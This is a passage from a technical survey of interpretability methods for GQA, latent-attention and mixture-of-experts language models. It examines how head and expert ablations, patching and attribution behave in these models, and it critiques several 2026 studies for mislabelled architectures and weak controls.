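The best lens also depends on what it is used for. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used lenses to choose the layer at which adding a vector would best change a model's answer. On Gemma-2-2B, the untrained logit lens picked the best layer or nearly the best for four of five kinds of question, while the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, the logit lens chose layer 24, the best layer, while the tuned lens chose layer 21, where steering achieved 8% of the best effect. But the tuned lens was better at showing the answer in the middle layers. On geography questions at layer 22, it raised the paper's readability score from 0.26 to 0.70.

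Sometimes the choice hardly matters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can stand in for closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions and found little difference, although it trained each lens only once.

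## Shared keys and values and the attention head as a unit

Direct logit attribution and circuit diagrams treat each attention head as a separate unit, which suits GPT-2. In a GQA model, several heads share their keys and values, so "ablate head 6" can mean two different interventions. Two studies from May 2026 compared MHA with GQA and reached opposite conclusions about which depends more on single heads. One compared units of different sizes, and the other labelled several GQA models as MHA.

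### Two ways to ablate a head

While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and in long texts this store takes up a lot of memory. GQA shrinks it. If a layer has $n_q$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ KV heads, each KV head serves $r = n_q / n_{kv}$ query heads. Counting from zero, query head $h$ uses KV head $g(h) = \lfloor h/r \rfloor$ and computes

$$A^{h}_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q^{h}_i \cdot k^{g(h)}_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad o^{h}_i = W_O^{h} \sum_j A^{h}_{ij}\, v^{g(h)}_j .$$

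*GQA* (2023) introduced the design and treats MHA and multi-query attention (MQA) as the design's two extremes. An MQA layer has only one KV head.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 KV heads in each layer, so $r$ is 6. Zeroing the output $o^6$ removes only head 6, while zeroing the values of KV head 1 removes heads 6 to 11, half of the layer's query heads. In Pythia-1.4B the two interventions have the same effect, because each of its 16 KV heads serves a single query head.

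Zeroing the keys instead of the values makes every score in the group zero, so the softmax gives all visible tokens equal weight. The six heads still write to the residual stream, but their output is now based on a plain average over those tokens. Activation patching has the same ambiguity, since copying a query from another run changes one head while copying a key or a value changes six. A paper that reports "head ablation" in a GQA model therefore has to state which vector was changed.

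The sharing of keys and values is easy to overlook, partly because common software copies the shared weights so that every query head appears to have its own, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) notes for the TransformerLens library.

### What the heads in a group have in common

Weight analysis still works on a GQA model, one query head at a time. The OV circuit of head $h$ is $W_O^{h} W_V^{g(h)}$, where $g(h)$ is the head's group, and its QK circuit combines $W_Q^{h}$ with $W_K^{g(h)}$, apart from the changes that RoPE and normalization make. But the heads in a group are no longer independent. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share a value matrix that reduces 4,096 numbers to 128, so all four can copy only the information in those 128 numbers. They differ in where they attend and in how $W_O^h$ maps the copied information back into the residual stream. If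 an earlier head's output always lies in the null space of the shared value matrix, its V-composition score is zero with all four.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, found signs of this sharing in trained models. They used each head's OV circuit to make a table of which output tokens a copied token promotes. They then measured how often the expected output ranked near the top for lists of related pairs, such as countries and their capitals. In the Llama 3.1 models, heads in the same group often implemented the same relation or its suppressive variant, in which a head lowers the capital's score instead of raising it. Both patterns fit the formula, since the output matrices can turn the same copied information into opposite effects.

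Four heads that promote capitals in Llama 3.1 may all rely on one value matrix that reads "country" from the residual stream, so they are weaker evidence of redundancy than four such heads in GPT-2. For the same reason, significance tests that treat every head as a separate observation may overstate the evidence.

### Latent attention

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek developed, takes sharing further. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each layer compresses a token's input $x_j$ into one short latent vector $c_j$, from which every head derives its own keys and values. A separate small key carries the position. Leaving out normalization,

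$$c_j = W_{DKV}\, x_j, \qquad k^{h}_j = \big[\,W_{UK}^{h} c_j \,;\, \mathrm{RoPE}(W_{KR}\, x_j)\,\big], \qquad v^{h}_j = W_{UV}^{h} c_j ,$$

where the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. The model stores only $c_j$ and the position key, and all heads use both.

In this form every head has its own keys and values, but software doesn't have to compute them. For the content part of the query, $q \cdot (W_{UK}^{h} c_j) = (W_{UK}^{h\top} q) \cdot c_j$, so the program can move $W_{UK}^{h}$ to the query side and, similarly, $W_{UV}^{h}$ to the output side. *TransMLA* (2025) notes that the layer then looks like MQA, with $c_j$ as the single key and value for all heads. The same trained weights therefore have many KV heads or one, depending on which of two equivalent formulas the code uses. Changing one head's values requires the formula with separate keys and values, because the other never computes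 them. Zeroing $c_j$ for every token removes what all heads in the layer copy.

The separate position key helps weight analysis because rotation affects only that key. The content part of the score therefore uses the same matrix at every distance, as in Pythia's unrotated dimensions. DeepSeek designed it for a different reason. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rotating the content keys would have prevented the program from moving $W_{UK}^h$ to the query side.

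Little is known about circuits in such models. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter MLA model with 24 layers of eight heads and found five induction heads, all in layer 12. They suggest that the shared latent vector encourages induction heads to gather in one layer, but acknowledge that they trained only one model, from one random start, and had no matching MHA model to compare it with. Even the strongest induction head gave only 25% of its attention to the expected token, while the best previous-token head gave 97% to its target. If the pattern held in other MLA models, zeroing the latent vector in that one layer would remove all the induction heads at once, and induction would seem to depend on a single component.

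S and colleagues also conclude that the latent vector keeps content and discards position. Their probe sorted tokens into 16 position ranges with 21.7% accuracy from the latent vector and 37.2% from the residual stream. They call 21.7% near chance, but chance is 6.25%, so the latent vector evidently still holds some information about position.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the global attention layers of the larger Gemma 4 models reuse their keys as values, so editing the shared projection changes both where a head attends and what it copies. The two smallest models reuse stored keys and values across layers, so ablating those keys and values can affect heads in more than one layer.

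### Does sharing concentrate circuits?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that GQA makes circuits more concentrated and therefore easier to study. He compared three Pythia models, which use MHA, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA, on three tasks: indirect object identification (the "Mary and John" task), predicting the next token in repeated random sequences (which requires induction), and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each task, he greedily removed heads one after another and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance. He tested factual recall twice, once with the facts each model knew and once with those that all three models in its family knew.

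| Model | Query heads per KV head | Names | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are similar in size, but induction required 22 ablations in Pythia and 6 in Qwen, and shared facts required 50 and 1. Pythia-160M's induction result means little because that model couldn't do the task even before ablation. If GQA causes the difference between the two larger models, most current models should be easier to analyze, and therefore to monitor, than GPT-2-era work suggests.

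However, one ablation in the Qwen rows appears to remove six or seven query heads. Venkatesh lists the five most important heads for the name task in each model, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B they are heads 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 of layer 0, which all use KV head 1. The lists for the other two Qwen models also consist of neighboring heads on a single KV head. Five separate ablations out of 336 would be very unlikely to rank this way by chance. Venkatesh explains that ablating a KV head removes all the query heads that share it, so the five entries are really one ablation counted five times.

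Counted in query heads, the Qwen2.5-1.5B circuit is clearly smaller than the Pythia-1.4B circuit only on facts. On the name task, Pythia-1.4B needs two heads removed, while the single Qwen2.5-1.5B ablation removes six, so the Pythia circuit is smaller. On induction, the six Qwen2.5-1.5B ablations remove between 6 and 36 query heads, depending on how many of them hit the same KV head, and Pythia's 22 falls within that range. On facts, the difference is still large, with fifty heads for Pythia-1.4B and six for Qwen2.5-1.5B. However, Pythia-6.9B needed only four heads removed for the facts it knew, fewer than the seven that one ablation removes in Qwen2.5-7B.

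It is also unclear what the most dramatic ablation removed. In the text, Venkatesh attributes a 97.2% drop in factual accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B to removing one KV head in layer 0, but according to the corresponding table's caption, every head in that layer was removed, which would be 12 query heads. The number of ablations needed for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B is also inconsistent, with eight given in the text and one in the results (table above). Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" between 0.5B and 1.5B, in which factual recall collapses onto a single bottleneck. If the smaller model also needs only one ablation, the bottleneck moves from layer 4 to layer 0 but doesn't become narrower.

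### Damage in the first layer

The location of the damage matters more than these inconsistencies. In both models, a KV head in layer 0 ranked as the most important unit for both names and facts (head 1 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 0 in Qwen2.5-7B). Tracking who gave a drink to whom has little in common with recalling France's capital, so a head that matters this much to both tasks may be doing something basic that every later layer relies on. Removing it could break the model in general and tell us very little about either circuit.

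Venkatesh's controls can't rule this out. For the name task, he ablated randomly chosen heads in the middle layers, which did no damage. For facts, ablations in other layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B even improved accuracy. These controls show that the position of the ablated heads matters, but they don't distinguish a circuit for names from a general dependence on layer 0. Distinguishing the two would require ablating a control in layer 0, such as the other KV head, and measuring how much the ablation harms prediction of ordinary text.

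*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which studied induction in GPT-2 and Pythia, shows how much the choice of control can change a result. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the outputs of a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads with their averages destroyed 97.1% of the model's gain from repetition. Doing the same to a random group of equal size, drawn from the remaining heads, destroyed 2.9%, which makes the original group look highly specific. But a random group matched layer by layer destroyed 90.5%. The layer-matched group shared 222 heads with the original, so it wasn't a clean control either, but relying on the 2.9% alone would have led to far too much confidence that the original group was specific.

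Pythia also differs from Qwen2.5 in a way that could produce a first-layer bottleneck without GQA. Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first MLP never receives the output of the first attention layer. In Qwen2.5 the MLP comes after attention and uses its output. Removing attention heads from layer 0 therefore changes the first MLP's input in Qwen2.5 but not in Pythia. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference, but a comparison between two families can't rule it out. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. He also used different prompts for facts, giving Pythia plain sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 a question-and-answer format.

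He also infers that a safety monitor built on a GQA circuit would behave more consistently, because Qwen2.5's top heads stayed the same whether he used each model's own facts or the shared ones, while Pythia's changed. But the two sets of facts overlapped much more in Qwen2.5. The shared facts made up 77% of the facts Qwen2.5-1.5B knew (230 of 299) and 70% for the 7B model, compared with 32% for Pythia-1.4B and 24% for Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-160M, where the overlap was 92%, the number of ablations didn't change either. Pythia's instability may therefore come largely from testing it on two different sets of facts.

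A narrower finding still holds for the two larger Qwen2.5 models. Removing some or all of the attention heads in layer 0 nearly eliminated their factual recall, while no single layer of Pythia-1.4B or Pythia-6.9B was that important for the shared facts. However, for the facts that Pythia-6.9B itself could recall, removing layer 16 eliminated recall completely. Sharing keys and values could explain the difference, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other differences between the models.

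### Models in the wrong column

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, seem to find the opposite. As a side experiment in a study of how similar representations are across models, they zeroed individual heads at three depths in six models, using 30 problems that each model had answered correctly. The most influential head tested in each model changed 43% to 63% of the answers in the four models they labelled MHA, and 20% in the two they labelled GQA. They conclude that interpretability findings from MHA models may not transfer to GQA models.

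Several of the labels are wrong. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists GQA for all its open models, including the 1.5B and the 3B. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma* (2024), the first 2B Gemma model has eight query heads and one KV head, which makes it MQA, the most extreme form of sharing. The 7B model from the same release does use MHA. The table shows the developers' head counts next to the results, with a dash where there is no value.

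| Model | Label in the study | Query / KV heads | Accuracy on 800 problems | Most answers changed by one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MHA | 12 / 2 | 55.0% | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | MHA | — | 41.6% | 46.7% |
| Gemma 1 2B | MHA | 8 / 1 | 24.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MHA | 16 / 2 | 56.4% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GQA | 8 / 4 | 64.8% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GQA | — | 63.6% | 20.0% |

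At least three of the four "MHA" models share keys and values, and they share them more heavily than Gemma 2 2B does. That leaves only SmolLM2-1.7B as a possible example of MHA, and one model isn't enough to compare architectures.

The data are also too limited to show that heavy sharing makes single heads more important. Each percentage comes from 30 problems, so 43.3% means 13 changed answers and 20% means 6. Taking the largest value over many heads also pushes the result up, more so in models with more heads. The two models with the lowest figures are the two most accurate of the six, so their answers may be harder to disturb. Gemma 1 2B got only about a quarter of the 800 problems right, and some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses that almost any change would undo.

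Even with correct labels, this experiment wouldn't contradict Venkatesh's, because Usama and Chang zeroed the outputs of single query heads, while he apparently removed whole groups. If six query heads that share a KV head can stand in for one another, removing any one of them may have little effect on a model even if removing all six has a large effect.

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026), also from May 2026, makes the same mistake. It examined where models process good and bad news, and compared Llama-3.2-1B, as the MHA model, with two GQA models from the Qwen2.5 family. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) lists 32 query heads and 8 KV heads for Llama-3.2-1B, so all three models use GQA. The main result, that bad news has its largest effect in earlier layers than good news, doesn't depend on the label, because the method patched the residual stream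 rather than individual heads. But the study also claims to show that the pattern holds in MHA models, and it offers no evidence for that.

These errors are easy to make. Chen and colleagues note that the software returns an attention pattern for each query head after copying the shared keys, so Llama-3.2-1B produces 32 patterns per layer, as an MHA model with 32 heads would. The terminology is also inconsistent. In the original paper, the number of groups means the number of KV heads. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports `num_groups = 2` for a 2B model with four KV heads, where the 2 is the number of query heads that share each KV head. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists the same model as MQA, which would mean a single KV head. Reporting the numbers of query and KV heads instead of a label would avoid the confusion.

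### The experiment that would settle it

To measure the effect of GQA, researchers would need to train models that differ only in how many KV heads they have. For example, they could give every model 16 query heads per layer and train versions with 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 KV heads on the same data in the same order, each from several random starts. Models with fewer KV heads would also have fewer parameters. Widening the MLPs would make up the difference but might shift computation from attention to the MLPs, so researchers could train some models with the extra width and some without.

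The ablations would then need to remove the same number of query heads. In a model with 4 KV heads, removing one KV head takes out four query heads. The fair comparison in the MHA model is to remove four random heads from the same layer, and to repeat this with many different sets of four. If removing the shared group does no more damage than removing a typical set, the apparent concentration comes from the size of the unit. If it does much more, sharing has changed how the model organizes the circuit. Removing query heads one at a time in both models would show whether the heads in a group can replace one another. The experiment should also measure each ablation's effect on ordinary text, to catch components whose removal damages the model in general.

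For induction this needn't take much compute, because Trott found previous-token heads early in training even in very small models. Factual recall would take larger models and more data.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a study of circuits, although Venkatesh calls for one. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) used a fairly similar method, training two-layer models on an induction task with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads and keeping the rest of the design the same. But it varied the total number of heads rather than how many shared keys and values, and it measured how well the models learned the task rather than which heads they used.

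Converting an existing model would take less compute than training new ones. *GQA* describes converting an MHA model to GQA by averaging the key and value weights of the heads in each group. A researcher could do this to Pythia, train it further, and give an unconverted copy the same extra training as a control. However, the converted model might keep circuits it learned under MHA even where a model trained with GQA from the beginning would have learned different ones.

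One useful test that requires no training is to remove the six query heads on KV head 1 of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time, then all together, and to do the same with the six on KV head 0. If one head accounts for most of the damage to factual recall, the circuit is concentrated in the sense that matters for GPT-2. If the damage appears only when all six are gone, the single ablation in Venkatesh's results removes a function spread over half a layer.

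## Mixture-of-experts layers and causal interventions

In a GQA model, a researcher has to check how many query heads an ablation removes. An ablation in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can also change which weights later layers use, because each MoE layer selects some of its weights separately for each token.

### The router and its experts

The experts that replace GPT-2's single large MLP are usually gated MLPs themselves. A small matrix $W_r$, the router, gives each expert a score for the current token, and only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run. If $T$ is this set of $k$ experts, the layer computes

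$$s = W_r x, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}} \;\text{ for } i \in T, \qquad y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x).$$

Each gate weight $g_i$ scales the output of a whole expert, while the gate inside a SwiGLU neuron scales only that neuron. The shared expert runs for every token, though many models have none. Some models apply the softmax to all experts before selecting $k$ of them, so the selected weights sum to less than one. Developers usually add a load-balancing penalty during training to keep the router from sending most tokens to a few experts.

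| Model | Routed experts per layer | Active per token | Shared expert | Possible active sets per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | No | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | No | 35,960 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | No | 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | No | 1.4 trillion |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | Yes | 1.4 trillion |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | Yes | 410 trillion |

Tools that treat the MoE layer as a single block still work, because the layer adds one vector to the residual stream. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) confirmed on two of IBM's Granite MoE models that the blocks' outputs add up to the stream almost exactly. Direct logit attribution can also treat each $g_i E_i(x)$ as a separate term. Gemma 4 normalizes the combined output of its routed experts, so each term there needs the same correction as a head in OLMo 2.

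### One intervention, two effects

In a dense model, patching an early activation changes the inputs to later layers but not their weights. In an MoE model, the changed inputs also reach the later routers, which may select different experts. If they do, the measured effect combines the patch's effect through the original experts with the effect of switching experts.

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped an active expert for an inactive one in two or three chosen layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, at the last token of a multiple-choice question. They recorded the change in the logit difference between the reference answer and its strongest competitor. The active experts also changed in at least one other layer in 91.5% of these interventions on Qwen3.6 and 83.5% on Gemma 4. On average, they changed in 3.2 other layers on Qwen3.6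 and 2.3 on Gemma 4.

They also ran every intervention with the expert selection in all other layers fixed to the original, which prevented rerouting. The average size of the effect fell only slightly, to 91% of its normal value in Qwen3.6 and 93% in Gemma 4. Individual effects changed more, but rerouting made some larger and others smaller, so the changes mostly canceled out in the averages. In Qwen3.6, the effect of the same intervention with and without rerouting differed by 0.058 logits on average, compared with an average effect of 0.108. In Gemma 4, the average difference was 0.123, compared with an average effect of 0.401.

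### The jump a gradient misses

Attribution patching replaces these experiments with a gradient, which doesn't capture switches between experts. Suppose a router selects the expert with the highest score for each token and always gives it a gate weight of 1. Expert A has a score of 1.00 and would add 2 to some logit, while expert B has a score of 0.98 and would subtract 1. Because A is selected and its weight is fixed, the gradient of the logit with respect to B's score is zero. If a patch in an earlier layer raises B's score by 0.01, the logit doesn't change, as the gradient predicts. If the patch raises it by 0.03, B replaces A and the logit falls by 3, but the predicted change is still zero.

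Computing gradients at more points between the original and the patched activation doesn't help, because the gradient is zero on both sides of the switch. If $f(t)$ is the logit as $t$ moves the activation from its original value at 0 to its patched value at 1, then

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \big[f(\tau_j^{+}) - f(\tau_j^{-})\big],$$

where the $\tau_j$ are the points at which some router changes its selection. Averaging more gradients gives a better estimate of the integral and leaves out the sum.

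Selecting more experts makes each jump smaller. A switch always replaces the active expert with the lowest score, so the layer's output jumps by $g_k(E_B - E_A)$, where $g_k$ is the smallest of the $k$ weights. If these weights sum to one, $g_k$ is at most 1/8 in a layer with eight active experts. The jumps might therefore be negligible in current models.

Xu and colleagues used a stronger version of attribution patching that adds second derivatives and samples five points, recomputing the routing at each. When the other layers kept their original experts, its average error was 0.0002 logits on Qwen3.6 and 0.0014 on Gemma 4. When those layers could change experts, the error rose to 0.055 on Qwen3.6 and 0.122 on Gemma 4, or about 51% and 30% of the average effect. On a subset of the interventions, sampling twenty points instead of five left the error at 0.057 on Qwen3.6 and lowered it from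 0.115 to 0.113 on Gemma 4.

Their correction estimates the effect of the switches separately. From one unmodified run, they record every router's scores and the outputs of candidate experts, including those that did not run. They use these records to build a simplified model that predicts the intervention's effect twice, once letting the choice of later experts change and once holding it fixed. They then add the difference between the two predictions to the gradient-based estimate. This cut the error by 60% to 63% on three sets of questions for Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% for Gemma 4. In a test of picking the five most influential of 32 interventions on Qwen3.6, their method found 79% of the top five, compared with 63% for the five-point method.

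The repair currently takes more computation than running the interventions, which removes the usual reason for using attribution patching. In earlier tests, it also helped less at the lower numerical precision that many people use to run models. For now, researchers can use gradients on an MoE model to choose candidates, then run the important interventions in full.

### Freezing the routing or letting it change

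Researchers can freeze the routing, forcing later layers to use the experts they selected in the original run, or leave it free. They can use frozen routing to measure how a component affected the output through the experts that originally ran, and free routing to measure what the model would do if the component were different. They need free routing to support a claim that removing a component would stop some behavior in deployment, because a deployed model's routing is not frozen.

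Both frozen and free routing can give misleading results. With frozen routing, an expert may receive inputs that the router would never have sent it, so the result describes a state the model can't reach on its own. With free routing, a component may look unimportant because a newly selected expert made up for its loss. Running the intervention both ways takes twice the compute, but the difference between the results directly measures the effect of rerouting.

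"Frozen" also has more than one meaning. Xu and colleagues fix which experts run but let their gate weights respond to the intervention, while other researchers fix the weights too. The ambiguity is worst when the component to remove is an expert. Suppose a layer has two active experts, A with a weight of 0.6 and B with a weight of 0.4, which would contribute 3 and 1 to a logit at full weight. The layer then contributes $0.6 \cdot 3 + 0.4 \cdot 1 = 2.2$. A third, inactive expert, C, would contribute 2 at full weight. If B and C were the two active experts, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

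| Way of removing A | Contribution afterwards | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Set A's output to zero and keep B's weight | 0.4 | −1.8 |
| Rescale B's weight to 1 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| Let the router select C in A's place | 1.4 | −0.8 |

All three are reasonable meanings of "ablate expert A", and the largest effect is more than twice the smallest. Readers can't compare numbers from different papers unless each paper states which meaning it used.

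### Tracing facts to experts

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used frozen routing to test whether a model's recall of a fact depends on one expert. They prompted Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B with text such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how much higher each model scored "Virginia" than "Milan". They then added noise to the subject's token vectors and restored the clean outputs at the last token, first for a whole MoE layer and then for single experts. For each model, they chose the layer and the expert using 128 facts and tested them on another 128.

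In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90, and restoring only expert 69 in that layer raised it by 0.46, or 51% as much. That was 0.40 more than restoring other active experts in the layer. Patching in the expert's output from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so the gain depended on the content of the fact. But restoring the expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction, and the expert ranked only about third, on average, among the layer's active experts. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the control experts, but the pair selected by the router did 0.30 better than random pairs, so the effect came from the pair rather than from one expert.

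Even this design doesn't fully exclude the effects of routing. The patch adds the expert's contribution in the clean run minus its contribution in the noisy run. If the noisy run didn't select that expert, its contribution there is zero, and the patched layer combines nine experts' outputs, which Qwen3 never does without the patch. Part of the restored preference could therefore come from undoing a routing change. Lu and colleagues describe their scores as conditional on the observed routing and don't claim to have found where the model stores facts.

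*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) excluded the experts that the router selected most often for a given type of fact. It scored each model by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For countries and their capitals, excluding the top ten experts lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen 1.5-MoE, from 1.0 to 0.76 in OLMoE, and from 1.0 to 0.93 in Mixtral. Mixtral's score fell less than OLMoE's even though Mixtral lost a larger share of its experts, about 4% of 256 compared with 1% of 1,024. The effect also depends on the type of fact. For countries and their languages, Qwen 1.5-MoE's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.92, so the claim that a model stores facts in a few experts is too general even for a single model.

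### Neurons that are absent for most tokens

A neuron in a dense MLP has an activation on every token, even if it is close to zero. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, 512 in each of its 256 routed experts and 512 in the shared one. Each token passes through eight routed experts and the shared expert, so the model computes 4,608 of the layer's neurons, or 3.5%. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a neuron in a routed expert has no activation on 97% of tokens.

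Software usually records a neuron's activation as zero when its expert doesn't run, which distorts ordinary statistics. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 2 when its expert runs, which happens on one token in 32. Its average over all tokens is then about 0.06. A researcher who ablates the neuron by setting it to its average would preserve its typical behavior by using 2 but nearly remove it by using 0.06. Routing also complicates comparisons between prompts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* splits the difference between two inputs into a part from the gate signals and a part from the second signals, and reports that this split has no equivalent for a whole MoE layer because the two inputs may go to different experts.

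Sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream avoid the problem, since the stream has a value at every token whichever experts ran. Public SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer, which Andy Arditi released in September 2025, are available for OpenAI's open-weight MoE model on Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* page. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) trained SAEs on activations of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Such features also carry information about routing. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, used them to predict which experts gpt-oss-20b would select, with an F1 score of 0.73. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

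A transcoder's task is harder because it must approximate the router and all the experts together. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features, almost exactly two for each neuron, so in principle it could copy every neuron by using one feature for positive activations and one for negative. But only 25.6% of the neurons had a matching feature, rising to 44.0% when training started from the neurons' own weights. By comparison, transcoders with 32,000 to 256,000 features matched 78% to 93% of the 10,240 neurons in one layer of the dense Gemma 3 4B.

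The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because the Gemma dictionaries were larger relative to the number of neurons. Copying neurons is also hard even without a router. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new gated MLP to imitate another Gemma 3 4B layer of the same size, it reproduced only 72.6% of the neurons. In the Qwen experiment, the transcoder that started from random weights favored neurons whose features fire often, so it is weakest on rarely active neurons. Failing to find a rare behavior among its features is therefore poor evidence that the layer doesn't compute it.

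### Whether experts are easier to interpret

Routing might also reduce the number of unrelated concepts each neuron represents, because an expert may handle only a few kinds of text. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested this on 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX code. They trained probes on between one and 64 neurons and compared the best result from any expert with the best from any dense MLP. Probes did better on MoE models, especially when they used a single neuron. OLMoE beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token. Models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts also tended to do better.

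The comparison favors the MoE models in several ways. Probes on an expert used only the tokens routed to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. Unless the sample is rebalanced after routing, an expert may also receive mostly positive examples, and with 90% positives, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95. Choosing the best of OLMoE's 1,024 experts also gives more chances of a lucky high score than choosing among a dense model's layers. The experiment shows that a neuron together with its router can identify many concepts, but it doesn't show how much the neuron contributes.

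Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence for the same conclusion without training a probe on each expert's own tokens. In dense models, the best neuron for a two-word phrase was almost never most active on the phrase itself, but in Gemma 4 26B-A4B it was for 20.1% of phrases. This difference could come from the large number of neurons in an MoE layer rather than from routing, but the benefit to someone analyzing the model is the same either way.

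Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, controlled the comparison better by training a five-layer MoE model and a five-layer dense one on the same billion tokens, with equal active parameters. They then trained a crosscoder, an SAE that reconstructs both models' activations from one set of features. Of its features, 910 were specific to the MoE model, 3,226 were specific to the dense one and 18,940 were shared. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. They conclude that the MoE model learns fewer but more specialized features. However, the MoE-only features were active more often than the shared ones, which is unexpected for specialized features, and nobody had yet examined what they respond to. The number of shared features is also doubtful. Some had opposite directions in the two models, and a standard crosscoder had labelled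 many features as shared although their directions were nearly unrelated.

Herbst and colleagues also propose analyzing whole experts instead of neurons. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each expert based on the passages where that expert's output was largest, and a second language model used the label to tell ten such passages from ten others. For most experts, the second model's F1 score was above 0.8. The labels describe narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology.

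Lasy and colleagues disagree that one label is enough. For each expert in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted its selection. They also grouped all features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single specialty should draw its features from one cluster, but experts in both models drew from about 11 on average, compared with 16.6 under random assignment. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. The method may exaggerate this variety because it assigns each feature to at most one expert, which splits up topics that several experts share, but the average is still far above one cluster.

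The two groups' scores are hard to compare because their tests differed. Herbst and colleagues used ten positive and ten negative passages, so always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positives and 85 negatives, so the same strategy gives 0.26. They also did not select the positives for being strong examples. On their test, labels written by Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, while descriptions built from many SAE features scored 0.49 and 0.60. The labels probably scored lower because they are based on the strongest examples, so they describe what an expert does when it is most active and miss much of the rest. Labels for single neurons have the same problem.

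A further test, which Herbst and colleagues offer as causal evidence, is weaker than it looks. They wrote new prompts to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts and found that the labelled expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the expected word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so nearly any expert that runs and helps predict the word will be in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert out 80% of the time, but choosing eight of 64 at random would leave it out 87.5% of the time. They also ranked the contributors by direct logit attribution, which involves no intervention. A better test would be to ablate the expert, once with the routing frozen and once with it free.

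### Expert paths and circuit search

Circuits should be far harder to find in MoE models than in dense ones, judging by the number of possible paths through the experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 1.4 trillion possible sets of active experts in each of its 48 layers, so a single token could take any of more than $10^{580}$ paths. A circuit found on one path may be absent on another. Lasy and colleagues also note the combinatorial number of paths, but they suggest that a path may be easier to interpret than a single expert because it is more specific.

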